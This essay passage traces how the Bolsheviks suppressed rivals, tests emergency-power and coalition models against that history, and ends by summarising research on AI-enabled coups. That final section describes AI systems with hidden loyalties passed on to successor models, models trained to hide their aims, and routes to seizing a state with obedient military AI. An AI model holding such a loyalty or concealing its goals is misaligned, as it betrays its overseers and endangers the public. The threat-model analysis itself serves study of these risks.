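Trotsky defended the necessity view in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936). He wrote that the Bolshevik leaders had banned the other parties in self-defence, not on principle, and had meant to lift the ban on factions as soon as conditions improved. Conditions did not improve, because the country was poor and exhausted and no revolution in the West came to its aid, and officials with no interest in democracy took over the party. Twiss (2009), in *Trotsky and the Problem of Soviet Bureaucracy*, finds that Trotsky held three main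 understandings of that bureaucracy between the revolution and 1936. His account of the leaders' intentions in 1921 is therefore a late one, written after he had lost his office and been exiled under the rule he had backed.

Serge's version is more convincing because he admits more. He was in Petrograd in March 1921 and knew that the government was lying about Kronstadt. He still sided with the party, very reluctantly, because he thought its fall would lead to chaos, then a peasant rising and a massacre of communists, and in the end another dictatorship, this one hostile to the workers. But he did not excuse everything on these grounds, and he later called the creation of the Cheka one of the Bolsheviks' worst mistakes.

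Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist, quotes Lenin's remark that large-scale industry had collapsed and "the proletariat has disappeared". He argues that with so few workers left, free elections to the soviets would not have produced a workers' government in 1921, and the party had to hold power on the workers' behalf until the factories reopened. The Petrograd strikes are a problem for this view, because enough workers evidently remained to make the government declare martial law. The French historian Pierre Broué says Lenin accepted that strikes in a workers' state could be a response to the faults of officials, but also blamed them on the workers' political immaturity. A party that reasons this way can discount almost any protest by the people it claims to represent.

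Other writers trace the suppression to Bolshevik beliefs. In *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918), Kautsky argued that dictatorship and democracy were opposite methods. He wrote that a democrat tries to refute contrary views, while a dictatorship calls for "the forcible suppression of their utterance". On this view, a party that had chosen dictatorship had already chosen censorship, whatever happened in the war. Kautsky deserves some credit for arguing this before most of the events that seem to support it.

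Schapiro's 1955 book describes a group of determined men who took power and kept others from sharing it. He thought the Bolsheviks still had options in 1921, when they were adopting much of the Mensheviks' economic programme and could have tried to govern with the people who had written it. The historian Richard Pipes went further, arguing that Lenin meant to rule alone from the start and welcomed civil war as the way to do it, so the war cannot excuse the dictatorship. Serge had answered this kind of argument years earlier. He accepted that Bolshevism contained the germ of what came later, but said it had contained many other germs too, and that it was unfair to judge a living man by the germs found at his autopsy.

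The Bolsheviks of 1917 were a fairly open and quarrelsome party. Rabinowitch, who studied Petrograd in the first year of their rule, thinks they changed as they improvised one measure after another in a fight for survival that often looked hopeless. He found that neither ideology nor an established habit of dictatorship explained very much. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick agrees that the war shaped the party's habits but points out that the Bolsheviks had expected a civil war and had chosen policies likely to bring one on, so the war was partly their own doing. On this reading, their beliefs, the war and their fear of losing office strengthened one another, and it makes little sense to single out one as the cause.

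Luxemburg had already described in *The Russian Revolution* in 1918 how an emergency measure could turn into a doctrine. She thought that expecting "the finest democracy" from the Bolsheviks would be asking for something superhuman when Germany had occupied much of their country and the German workers had failed to help them. The danger, in her view, would begin if they came to "make a virtue of necessity" and turn tactics that circumstances had forced on them into a complete theory for socialists everywhere.

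Luxemburg also suggested how to tell an emergency measure from a lasting restriction. She accepted that the government had to break the civil servants' strike after the October Revolution, even by taking away their political rights, as a concrete measure for a concrete purpose. She objected when the Bolsheviks wrote the loss of the vote into their constitution for whole sections of society, as "a general rule of lasting effect" (in the translation published by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation). Her deeper worry was that a government that suppressed free public life would lose the only means by which people could discover and correct its mistakes.

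By her test, the demand that Kronstadt surrender was a concrete measure and the ban on factions was a general rule. She had also feared that the Bolsheviks' tactics would acquire a theoretical basis, and they did. Her former colleague Paul Levi published the pamphlet after her death, and the Hungarian communist philosopher Lukács (1923), in *History and Class Consciousness*, complained that it was meant as a blow at "the theoretical basis of Bolshevik organisation and tactics".

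### The measures set beside the war

The dates allow a rough test of these explanations. The table dates the full civil war from the revolt of the Czechoslovak Legion in late May 1918 to Wrangel's departure in mid-November 1920. It includes the main occasions when the Bolsheviks eased repression.

| Date | Measure | Military situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the full civil war** | | |
| 9 November 1917 | Press decree | Kerensky's troops advancing on Petrograd |
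| 11 December 1917 | Order to arrest the Kadet leaders | Kaledin's revolt on the Don |
| 20 December 1917 | Founding of the Cheka | Armistice with Germany; fighting in the south |
| 19 January 1918 | Closing of the Constituent Assembly | Red forces gaining ground in the south |
| April 1918 | Raids on the Moscow anarchists; break-up of the Yaroslavl soviet | Peace with Germany; a small White army retreating in the far south |
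| **During it** | | |
| 14 June 1918 | Expulsion of the Mensheviks and Right SRs | Czechoslovaks and an SR government on the Volga |
| July 1918 | Removal of the Left SRs from the soviets | Volga front widening; Allied troops in the north |
| November 1918 – February 1919 | *Readmission of the Mensheviks; amnesty for the SRs* | Kolchak in power in Siberia and preparing to attack |
| October 1920 | *Political freedoms for anarchists* | Wrangel attacking from Crimea |
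| **After it** | | |
| 26 November 1920 | Attack on Makhno; arrests of anarchists | Wrangel gone for about ten days |
| Early 1921 | Arrest of the Menshevik and SR leaders | No White army in European Russia; strikes and peasant revolts |
| 16 March 1921 | Ban on factions | Kronstadt about to fall; final peace with Poland two days away |
| June–August 1922 | Trial of the SR leaders | No front in European Russia; Japanese troops in the Far East |

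Most of the restrictions fall outside the years of full civil war. The most revealing moment is probably 23 April 1918, when Lenin told the Moscow Soviet that the civil war was, in the main, over. He was wrong, but he presumably believed it, so he should have expected a quick return to the normal conditions under which the press decree had promised a press law. Yet he did nothing to advance that law, and that spring local Bolsheviks were breaking up soviets that had voted against them.

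The relaxations are just as hard to explain by necessity alone, because they came during the war. The Bolsheviks let the Mensheviks back in when Kolchak was building an army in Siberia, and promised the anarchists freedom when they needed Makhno's cavalry against Wrangel. In both cases they had something to gain from other socialists. They withdrew the promise to the anarchists once Wrangel had gone, and arrested the Menshevik leaders a few months later. A strong White army therefore sometimes made the Bolsheviks more tolerant of the rest of the left. The violence did not follow this pattern, since the mass shootings of the Red Terror came in the autumn of 1918, when the war was going badly and a would-be assassin had just wounded Lenin.

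Defenders of the necessity view have two good replies. First, historians disagree about when the civil war began, and some date it from the fighting around Petrograd and Moscow within days of the seizure of power. Second, a government can reasonably act on a danger it sees coming, and the Bolsheviks did expect a war. These replies considerably strengthen the case that the press decree and the Cheka were necessary. They are much weaker as a defense of closing the Constituent Assembly, which happened while the Red forces were winning and gave the SRs their best reason to take up arms.

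The other reply, that 1921 was an emergency too, is partly right. Tens of thousands of armed peasants were in revolt in Tambov province alone, and Lenin had some reason to compare the danger to Denikin. But Denikin was a general with foreign weapons, while the rebels of 1921 were largely workers, sailors and peasants who wanted food, trade and new elections. If a government may suspend elections because too many people want to vote it out, the emergency can last as long as the government is unpopular, and it will probably stay unpopular if it holds on to power by force.

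The chronology does not support doctrine alone as the explanation either. If the Bolsheviks had already settled on one-party rule, they would probably not have come within nine votes of repealing their own press decree, taken the Left SRs into government or printed a quarter of a million copies of an opposition platform. If each of these was a tactical concession, doctrine explains tolerance as well as suppression and so predicts neither.

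Fear of losing office fits better. The government closed the Assembly after losing the election to it, expelled the Mensheviks and SRs after they had won city soviets, and attacked Kronstadt when the sailors demanded a free vote. But it does not explain every case. The Kadets had less than five per cent of the vote, the anarchists did not want office, and the SRs had almost no organisation left by the time of their trial. The groups the Tenth Congress banned had lost by a very wide margin. Lenin can only have feared them for what they might do later, if a split in the party gave outsiders an opening.

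A comparison with Georgia, which the Mensheviks ruled from 1918 until the Red Army invaded in February 1921, supports the same conclusion. The Mensheviks were also Marxists facing war, economic collapse and armed risings, and at times they suppressed the local Bolsheviks harshly. But they were popular enough to risk a contested national election in 1919, and they won about four-fifths of the vote.

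The most likely explanation is that Bolshevik doctrine made the leaders unwilling to give up power, and their lack of support meant that any free vote might force them to. The war made them harsher and gave them a justification for suppression that many other socialists accepted. But they continued the suppression after the war ended, which suggests that the war was not why they considered it necessary.

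### Emergencies in modern democracies

Judging whether emergencies generally do this kind of damage requires evidence from more than one country. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

They had described an earlier version of the work in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article for the political science site Good Authority. They used ratings from V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg that surveys more than 3,000 country experts, to identify 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for influences such as economic development and inequality. The estimated increase in risk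 was 59 per cent in this version, a fair amount different from the later estimate. They also reported that 86 per cent of the democracies in which an emergency coincided with a serious decline went on to collapse.

The 75 per cent increase is relative. If, for illustration, a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance would rise to 3.5 per cent under an emergency. Most emergencies would still end without lasting harm.

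A bigger problem is that the crisis that prompts an emergency may also cause the democratic decline. Governments declare emergencies after coup attempts, riots and insurgencies, any of which might weaken a democracy by itself. In Turkey, one of Lührmann and Rooney's examples, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees after the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. The decrees plainly did harm, but the country was already in trouble, since part of its army had just tried to seize power. Cause can also run the other way, because a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to look for an emergency. Adjusting for income and inequality does not remove either problem.

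Whether democracy declines during a state of emergency seems to depend partly on what the emergency was declared over. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, studied 170 countries from 1960 to 2019, comparing each country with its own past. Emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with a decline in democratic institutions, those over terrorism with no change, and those over natural disasters with an improvement. The improvement was 0.219 on V-Dem's main index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. That is far too large to believe as the effect of an emergency declaration alone, and the study gives full figures only for natural disasters. But Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, similarly found that in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies over domestic events caused by people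 were associated with decline, while those over natural disasters were not.

Emergency powers apparently do no damage after floods, which suggests that they are not harmful in themselves. Governments may misuse them mainly when they have an opponent to use them against. It may equally be that conflict does the damage and emergency powers add little. Separating these explanations would require comparing countries that declared an emergency with countries that faced very similar conflicts and did not, and there are probably too few such cases to show much.

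The Bolsheviks would be hard to place in such data anyway, because they ruled through successive urgent decrees without a general declaration that a researcher could count. Modern governments sometimes do the same. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Breaches of the constitution are not a reliable sign of harm either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 declarations and classes only 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful, while Lührmann and Rooney worry that leaders can do the damage under cover of the law.

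*Pandemic Backsliding*, a V-Dem policy brief from the Covid-19 pandemic, names two common abuses: measures that go further than a crisis requires, and measures that stay in force after it has eased. The press decree is a clear case of the second. The ban on factions is a stranger case, because the Bolsheviks introduced it after winning the civil war and justified it by saying that victory had made things more dangerous.

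Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court, opposition parties that could investigate the government, and well-designed emergency rules. Bolshevik Russia came closest to having such a court in November 1917, when Larin proposed a tribunal and the Central Executive Committee rejected it. The Mensheviks and Right SRs could question the government from their seats on that committee only until they were expelled in June 1918.

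## Why ruling coalitions expel members, and how long the survivors rule

Rulers can turn on their partners even without a doctrine or a war pushing them to do so. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) built a mathematical model of how this happens (final version published in 2008). They assumed that the members of a ruling group have unequal power, that each wants the largest possible share of control, and that none can make a promise the others can rely on.

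### How the model works

Each member has a fixed amount of power, which could represent soldiers, votes or money. Someone proposes a smaller ruling group and the members vote, with each vote weighted by power. If the members in favour hold more than half of the total power, they expel everyone outside the proposed group, and the expelled members lose their power permanently. The survivors can then expel one another in the same way, until no further proposal passes.

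Members care most about being in the group that remains at the end. If they could survive in more than one such group, they prefer the one with the least total power, because they would hold a larger share of it. They know each other's power and can work out what would follow each expulsion.

This foresight can stop a majority from expelling anyone. A self-enforcing coalition is a ruling group in which no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. To find the group that ends up ruling, one starts with the smallest groups and works upwards:

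- A single member always holds, because there is nobody left to expel.
- For a larger group, list every smaller subgroup that has more than half of its power and would itself hold.
- If there is no such subgroup, the whole group holds. If there are several, the one with the least total power takes over.

A coalition is stable when it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of the coalition's total power.

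A coalition of two doesn't last if one member is even slightly more powerful, because the stronger member has more than half of their combined power and expels the weaker. If their powers are 3 and 4, for example, the stronger has 4 of the total 7. A coalition of two exactly equal members would last, but the model leaves out this case as a coincidence.

A coalition of three members, A, B and C, with powers 3, 4 and 5, is stable. None of them has more than half of the total power of 12, so none can act alone, but any two could expel the third. Suppose B proposes to A that they expel C. A refuses because B, the stronger of the two, would then expel A as well. In every other pair, the weaker member has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

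If a member with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and the original three have 12 of it between them. They are already stable as a group, so they expel the newcomer. The newcomer could try to split them by offering one or two of them an alliance, but it is stronger than any two of them combined, so whoever accepted would be expelled next. A newcomer with more than 12 would have expelled all three. In this model, the strongest member is in the worst position if it can't rule alone.

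A coalition whose members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10 expels the weakest. Their total power is 23, so a subgroup needs at least 12 to win.

| Subgroup that could win | Total power | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with any one other | 12, 14 or 17 | No, the 10 expels its partner |
| 2, 4, 7 | 13 | No, the 7 outweighs the other two |
| 2, 4, 10 | 16 | No, the 10 outweighs the other two |
| 2, 7, 10 | 19 | No, the 10 outweighs the other two |
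| 4, 7, 10 | 21 | Yes, the 4 and 7 together outweigh the 10 |

The member with 2 threatens nobody, but the others don't need their help to keep the member with 10 in check, and each gets a larger share without them.

If the members have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, with each size one more than twice the previous one. A group of seven is stable because any majority that expelled the rest would have four, five or six members, three of whom could then take over. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

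### The Left SRs and Stalin's Politburo

The Bolsheviks and the Left SRs governed as a two-party coalition. The Bolsheviks had more armed men and more delegates, so under the model the Left SRs were never safe, and the rules they had obtained to make the cabinet answer to the Central Executive Committee could not protect them. They stayed in the cabinet for three months and in the soviets for about four more.

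The model predicts the result correctly, but not how it came about. The Left SRs resigned from the cabinet over the peace treaty, and the Bolsheviks removed them from the soviets only after the Left SRs killed the German ambassador. In the model, no member would leave the coalition voluntarily. The model also can't easily explain why the Bolsheviks took them in, since the stronger of two parties has no reason to share power. The likely reason is that the two parties had different kinds of power in December 1917, which a single number for each cannot describe. The Bolsheviks had the support of the soldiers in the capital, while the Left SRs had a following in the villages. By the following summer the government was taking grain by force, and probably had less use for partners whom the peasants liked.

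The historical example in the published model comes from the same party a generation later. The Politburo was the small committee that ran the Communist Party and, in practice, the country. Of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, the Politburo itself sent 17 to their deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, where Stalin has 20. Expelling anyone takes more than half of the total of 42, so Stalin cannot do it alone. The other four have 22 together and could expel him, but the member with 10 refuses because the three weakest, with 12 together, would expel him next. All five therefore stay. If any of the other four dies, Stalin has more than half and can expel everyone else. If Stalin dies, the three weakest expel the member with 10.

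They apply this to three episodes. Mikhail Tomsky killed himself in 1936 and Sergo Ordzhonikidze in 1937, and Stalin then had many current and former Politburo members shot. After Andrei Zhdanov died in 1948, his rivals Lavrenty Beria and Georgy Malenkov helped bring about the execution of Zhdanov's allies. When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria controlled the police and looked like the strongest of the survivors. His colleagues arrested him within four months and had him shot that December.

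Beria's fall fits the model well. The purge of the 1930s fits badly, because Tomsky's death was more a result of the purge than a cause of it. He had lost his Politburo seat in 1930 and shot himself after defendants at the trial of Zinoviev and Kamenev named him as an accomplice. The five power values in the example are also invented. Nobody has measured how much power Beria had, and freely chosen numbers can fit many different outcomes. The example is therefore better evidence that such killings could happen without ideology or cruelty than that they actually happened that way.

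### What the model leaves out

In the model, coalition members want only a larger share of control and have no beliefs about how to govern. People with only that motive would not have acted like the five Bolsheviks who left the Central Committee in November 1917 or the Left SRs who left the cabinet, who gave up power on principle. Beliefs can therefore break up a coalition that would be stable in the model, and presumably they can also hold together one that would be unstable.

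Real politicians also lack the foresight that the model gives its members. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin in 1923 to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin, and within a few years Stalin turned on them both. A member with power 3 in the model would have foreseen this and refused. The model probably understates how often coalitions expel people, because it assumes that weaker members recognise when they are helping to cause their own removal.

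The model also leaves out outside enemies, an omission that matters more for the Russian case. Without an enemy, the survivors lose nothing by expelling a partner. The Bolsheviks often did have something to lose, which is probably why they tolerated the Mensheviks and Makhno for a time during the civil war. A partner whose help is worth more than their share of power is fairly safe, but only while the others need that help.

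The model has no rules that could make a promise binding, but some real rules do bind, such as the two-thirds requirement that saved Shlyapnikov's seat on the Central Committee in 1921.

Yet a stricter rule doesn't always protect members. If the group with powers 3, 4 and 5 again faced a choice, but every expulsion now needed more than two-thirds of the group's power, the 4 and the 5 could expel the 3, because together they have 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. Under simple majority rule the 4 would have refused to join in, for fear that the 5 would expel it next. Under the new rule the 5 would have only 56 per cent of the remaining power, too little to expel the 4, so the 4 would no longer have that reason to refuse.

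Egorov and Sonin, two of the model's creators, accept in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024) that the political institutions of dictatorships may help economic growth at some stages, but argue that these institutions mainly serve to keep the elite unaccountable. If they are right, rules that let rulers trust one another may make a dictatorship last longer without making it treat anyone else better.

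### Why revolutionary regimes last

The model predicts which group will remain, but not how long it will rule. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way 2022) provides the best evidence on how long such groups rule. From all 355 autocracies since 1900, it selects those that came to power in a violent revolution from below, as the old state collapsed, and then tried to transform society by force. This excludes military coups, and also the Nazis, who took office through existing institutions with the support of state officials. Twenty regimes qualify, including those of Russia, Mexico, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran.

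They estimate that 71 per cent of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years, against 19 per cent of the others. In any year, a revolutionary regime was about a fifth as likely to break down as another regime. The difference remained when they adjusted for income, growth, oil and the type of regime. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier version of the analysis. According to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*, that article found an average lifespan of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 for the rest.

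The 71 per cent figure seems to leave out two of the twenty regimes, Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which fell within months. The comparison is still fair, because the data on other autocracies also omit governments that collapsed in their first calendar year. But an estimate of a new revolutionary government's chances should include both regimes. Of all twenty, thirteen, or 65 per cent, have now passed thirty years.

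Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the enemies that revolutionaries make. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says that in 1917 the Bolsheviks barely controlled a few couches in a former girls' school. A new government that weak would normally look for allies, but the Bolsheviks abolished private property, stopped payments on bonds and repudiated Russia's foreign debts. Policies like these provoke the people they hurt, at home and abroad, and war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions.

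War destroyed some of the new governments. Those that survived came out of it stronger, for three reasons.

When the leaders are under attack, they stay together because a colleague who leaves looks like a traitor. After Lenin fell ill, Trotsky pledged loyalty to the group of three that had shut him out of the leadership, even though open opposition might have worked then. Levitsky and Way think the perceived threat from the West held him back. The coalition model does not account for this kind of restraint.

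The regime also builds its own army and police, because the old forces have collapsed. Revolutionaries put their comrades in command and place political officers at every level. The armed forces overthrew only two of the twenty regimes, although coups were the main way governments fell during the Cold War. Stalin purged 90 per cent of his top officers in 1937–1938 and still faced no challenge from the army.

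Lastly, war gives the regime an excuse and the means to destroy its rivals, including any church, landowning class or trade union that could support an opposition later. Levitsky and Way cite the Mensheviks and SRs as parties the civil war allowed the Bolsheviks to wipe out. The connection seems less direct, since the Bolsheviks finished off both parties only after the war, but they did so with a political police that had grown enormously during the fighting.

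It is hard to know how much of this durability the wars produced. A party disciplined enough to seize a collapsing state and then win a civil war might have ruled for decades even if nobody had attacked it. Levitsky and Way answer a similar worry by noting that revolutions happen where the state is weak, which should make the new regime short-lived. This is a good reply to the claim that conditions in the country explain the regime's survival, but it is less convincing if the explanation is the party's own discipline.

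### Hungary, Bolivia, Algeria and Nicaragua

Hungary's communists followed the Bolsheviks' example in 1919 and lost power after about four months, when Romania invaded with Allied backing. Radical governments in Finland, Cambodia and Afghanistan were also defeated militarily. All four ruled small countries vulnerable to foreign attack. Levitsky and Way suggest that size and location explain why these governments fell and the Bolsheviks survived, though they say there are too few cases to be confident. In a smaller country, the Bolsheviks' recklessness could easily have cost them power too.

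Other revolutionaries avoided war by backing down. In Bolivia, the party that took power in 1952 depended on American support and dropped its more radical plans when it could. The trade unions remained strong, and the army overthrew the government after twelve years. The theory predicts this for a regime that makes peace with its opponents.

Algeria fits less well, because its revolutionaries came to terms with France soon after independence in 1962 and left in place the country's network of mosques, which Islamist opponents later used to organise. The regime has still survived palace coups, mass protests and a civil war in the 1990s, probably with help from oil revenue. It seems that a government can compromise with powerful interests, fail to eliminate its rivals and still last for more than sixty years.

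Nicaragua is the most useful comparison with Russia. The Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement, came to power in 1979 and fought a long war against US-backed rebels. They had a united leadership and a loyal army, but did not destroy their rivals. The Catholic Church and private business kept operating, an opposition newspaper published under intermittent censorship, and other parties won 35 of the 96 seats in the 1984 election.

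On 25 February 1990 the Sandinistas held another election, which they "expected to win easily" (Dore and Weeks, *The Red and the Black*). They lost decisively and handed over the government. *Electoral Defeat of the Sandinista Regime*, a review of books about the result, discusses why so few observers had expected the defeat.

Levitsky says in the interview with Democracy Paradox that the Sandinistas were compelled to hold the election, and that the Church and private business gave a weak-looking opposition the organisation it needed. Dunkerley, however, writes in *Reflections on the Nicaraguan Election* that the Sandinistas freely held a fair vote, and points out that nobody had beaten them militarily. The war and a ruined economy put them under heavy pressure, but they still had an army that could have kept them in office.

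The Bolsheviks faced a choice in January 1918 comparable to the Sandinistas' in 1990. They had lost the Constituent Assembly election, and they sent soldiers to lock the assembly's doors. The Sandinistas accepted defeat, survived as a party, kept much of their influence over the army and returned to office by election in 2007. However, the Bolsheviks had good reason to doubt that the Whites would treat them as gently as Nicaragua's new government treated the Sandinistas.

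Twenty cases are few for a theory with this many steps. In a review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), the book that sets out the theory, Dimitrov points out that only six of the twenty regimes went through the whole sequence and developed a united elite, a strong and loyal security force and a society without independent rivals. Five of the six were plainly communist, and many scholars would also count the sixth, Angola, as communist. So regimes may last because of communist rule rather than revolution.

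Dimitrov also questions the decision to leave out thirteen regimes under foreign control. Nine of them were communist, including six in Eastern Europe that came to power without a revolution of their own. He argues that all of these except Poland's developed the same three strengths, and they ruled for about forty years, well past the thirty-year mark.

Levitsky and Way partly answer this by noting that every communist regime to survive into the twenty-first century came out of a violent revolution. The East European governments fell quickly once the Soviet Union stopped supporting them. Communist rule may have been enough to keep a government in power for forty years with Soviet tanks nearby, but not to keep it there longer without outside help. This is hard to test with so few regimes to compare.

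### How Soviet rule ended

The Bolsheviks and their successors ruled for 74 years. According to *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2011), virtually no Western expert, scholar or politician foresaw the end. In the early 1980s the organised opposition consisted of a small number of dissidents, whom the police watched closely. The regime had suppressed rival parties so effectively that the threat to its rule had to start inside the Communist Party.

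The unity of the early years had faded by then. After the Second World War the Soviet leaders no longer feared that foreign powers would destroy them, and the people who had made the revolution were dying. Ambition and patronage replaced shared danger as the reasons for loyalty. Levitsky and Way cite an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze, which found that the authorities used large-scale force against protests far less often from the mid-1960s on.

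Mikhail Gorbachev became the party's general secretary in March 1985. He relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and in 1990 gave up the party's legal monopoly on power. Way calls this "a collapse by suicide" and thinks the regime could have lasted much longer without these reforms. Levitsky gives more weight to the regime's age, because he thinks revolutionary regimes gradually become ordinary dictatorships once their founders have gone, and then fall for ordinary reasons, as Mexico's did after its economic crises. The two views are compatible, since an ageing regime might have survived for decades under a general secretary who did not attempt these reforms.

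Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, describes the Soviet collapse as a revolution from above, in which one part of the elite defeated another. Boris Yeltsin's career supports this. The leadership removed him as head of the Moscow party in 1987 and from the Politburo soon afterwards. In the coalition model, an expelled member loses all power for good, and under Stalin that was usually true. By 1989, however, elections gave expelled officials a way to regain power. Yeltsin, who had kept his freedom, won a seat in the new parliament that year, and in June 1991 he was elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic.

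Many other officials had little reason to fight for the system. An American Affairs review of a history of the collapse quotes a Russian columnist who described the bargain these officials wanted in 1990. The democrats would let them retreat "safely and with full pockets", and in return the officials would not jail or shoot the democrats.

On 19 August 1991 eight senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB (the successor to the Cheka), tried to stop the changes. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, declared a six-month state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. They also closed all but nine national and Moscow newspapers and, like the Bolsheviks in 1917, called the restriction temporary.

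Yeltsin denounced the coup from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people came to defend the building. The plotters prepared an assault, but commanders in the army and the KGB's special forces would not carry it out. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the second night. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup was over.

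Soviet soldiers were still sometimes willing to shoot. They had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989, Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in January 1991. But Gorbachev had denied ordering the violence in Tbilisi and Vilnius, so an officer outside the parliament in August 1991 could expect to be blamed if an attack went wrong. He would also have been firing on Russians in the capital and acting against an elected president on the orders of a committee that might not last the week.

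The month after the coup, The New York Review of Books (1991) compared it with Beijing in 1989, where the army did crush the protests around Tiananmen Square. China's leading reformer, Deng Xiaoping, sided with the hardliners, and his authority was just enough to overcome divisions in the military. According to the article, it was conceivable that Soviet communism would have survived if Gorbachev had joined the plotters. Deng was also a veteran of the revolution, and China's rulers had been in power for only forty years. By 1991 nobody in Moscow had comparable standing with the army.

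The coup destroyed the Soviet system its leaders had wanted to save. Several republics declared independence within days, as openDemocracy's *Where does key to political change in post-Soviet space lie* (2016) recounts. *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* argues that the party apparatus, the secret police and the defence ministry might ordinarily have held the country together, but their part in the coup had discredited them. On 6 November, one day before the anniversary of the Bolshevik seizure of power, Yeltsin banned the Communist Party in Russia by decree. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved in December, and Gorbachev resigned on the 25th.

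## How one developer might remove its rivals, and why the result could last

The leaders of the August 1991 coup had tanks in Moscow, but their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a future in which a coup no longer depends on people who could refuse to take part. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that established democracies would also be at risk.

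The AI they have in mind does not exist yet. It would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems were plausible within five or ten years.

A large part of the danger is the number of AI workers one developer could run. By one estimate, a developer could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. The copies would need no sleep or holidays, so each would work about five times as many hours as a person, and together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that one copy needs no more computation than a human brain, and nobody knows whether AI will be that efficient. But even a hundredth of the lower total would be equivalent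 to 50 million expert workers, far more than the number of people in any army.

### Obedient workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI systems that took over these jobs could be made to obey a single person. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this to happen by default, because there would be pressure for military and government AI to follow the law. But company heads and heads of state would have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems long before any of them thought of a coup. In one of their examples, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers reject the idea because it would slow work down.

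Training an AI system to obey the law would not reliably stop it from helping one group remove its rivals. The Central Executive Committee had the authority to expel the Mensheviks and Right SRs in June 1918, so a system trained only to follow the law would have had no reason to refuse to help. In January 1918, the soviets and the Constituent Assembly both claimed supreme authority, so it would have been unclear which law to follow. Davidson and colleagues recognize this problem and think it may be hard to write rules that reliably prevent coups without making AI much less useful for other things. They also expect less scrutiny in a crisis, when the threat of war could rush military AI into use, or a head of state could deploy it under emergency powers.

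An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that used it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading developer, because AI systems will increasingly build their own successors. An executive who controlled one generation could have it pass the same loyalty to the next, and eventually to systems that governments buy. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. Davidson and colleagues accept that this deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could easily put it into a prominent model without co-workers noticing. The risk grows as AI replaces those co-workers. Detection methods may also improve, so it is unclear whether hidden loyalties would become harder to find.

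The last danger is that a few people have the strongest AI to themselves. If everyone had equally good systems, different groups could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to fall because training costs are rising quickly and the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the developers into one national project, to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A developer with a large enough lead could extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them, though only sabotage is plainly illegal.

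Power could also become concentrated within each developer. In 2025 many employees could use the strongest models without the usual safeguards, some months before the public got restricted versions. Developers will have good reasons to limit access as the models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Safety rules could therefore leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has.

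### From these dangers to political control

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways someone could turn such advantages into control of a state. Most, but not all, require the armed forces to have replaced many soldiers with machines. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

| Route | Who is best placed to use it | What has to happen first |
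|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one commander | Head of state or senior officer | The armed forces adopt it with a badly designed chain of command |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Executive at a developer | The armed forces adopt it and the auditors miss the problem |
| Someone hacks military AI | A small group with far better AI for hacking | The armed forces adopt systems that share the same weaknesses |
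| Someone secretly builds a private force | Executive at a dominant developer, or an official who abuses procurement | AI can design and manufacture weapons with hardly any people |
| A leader removes legal checks, or officers stage an ordinary coup | Head of state or senior officers | They have much better AI advice than their opponents |

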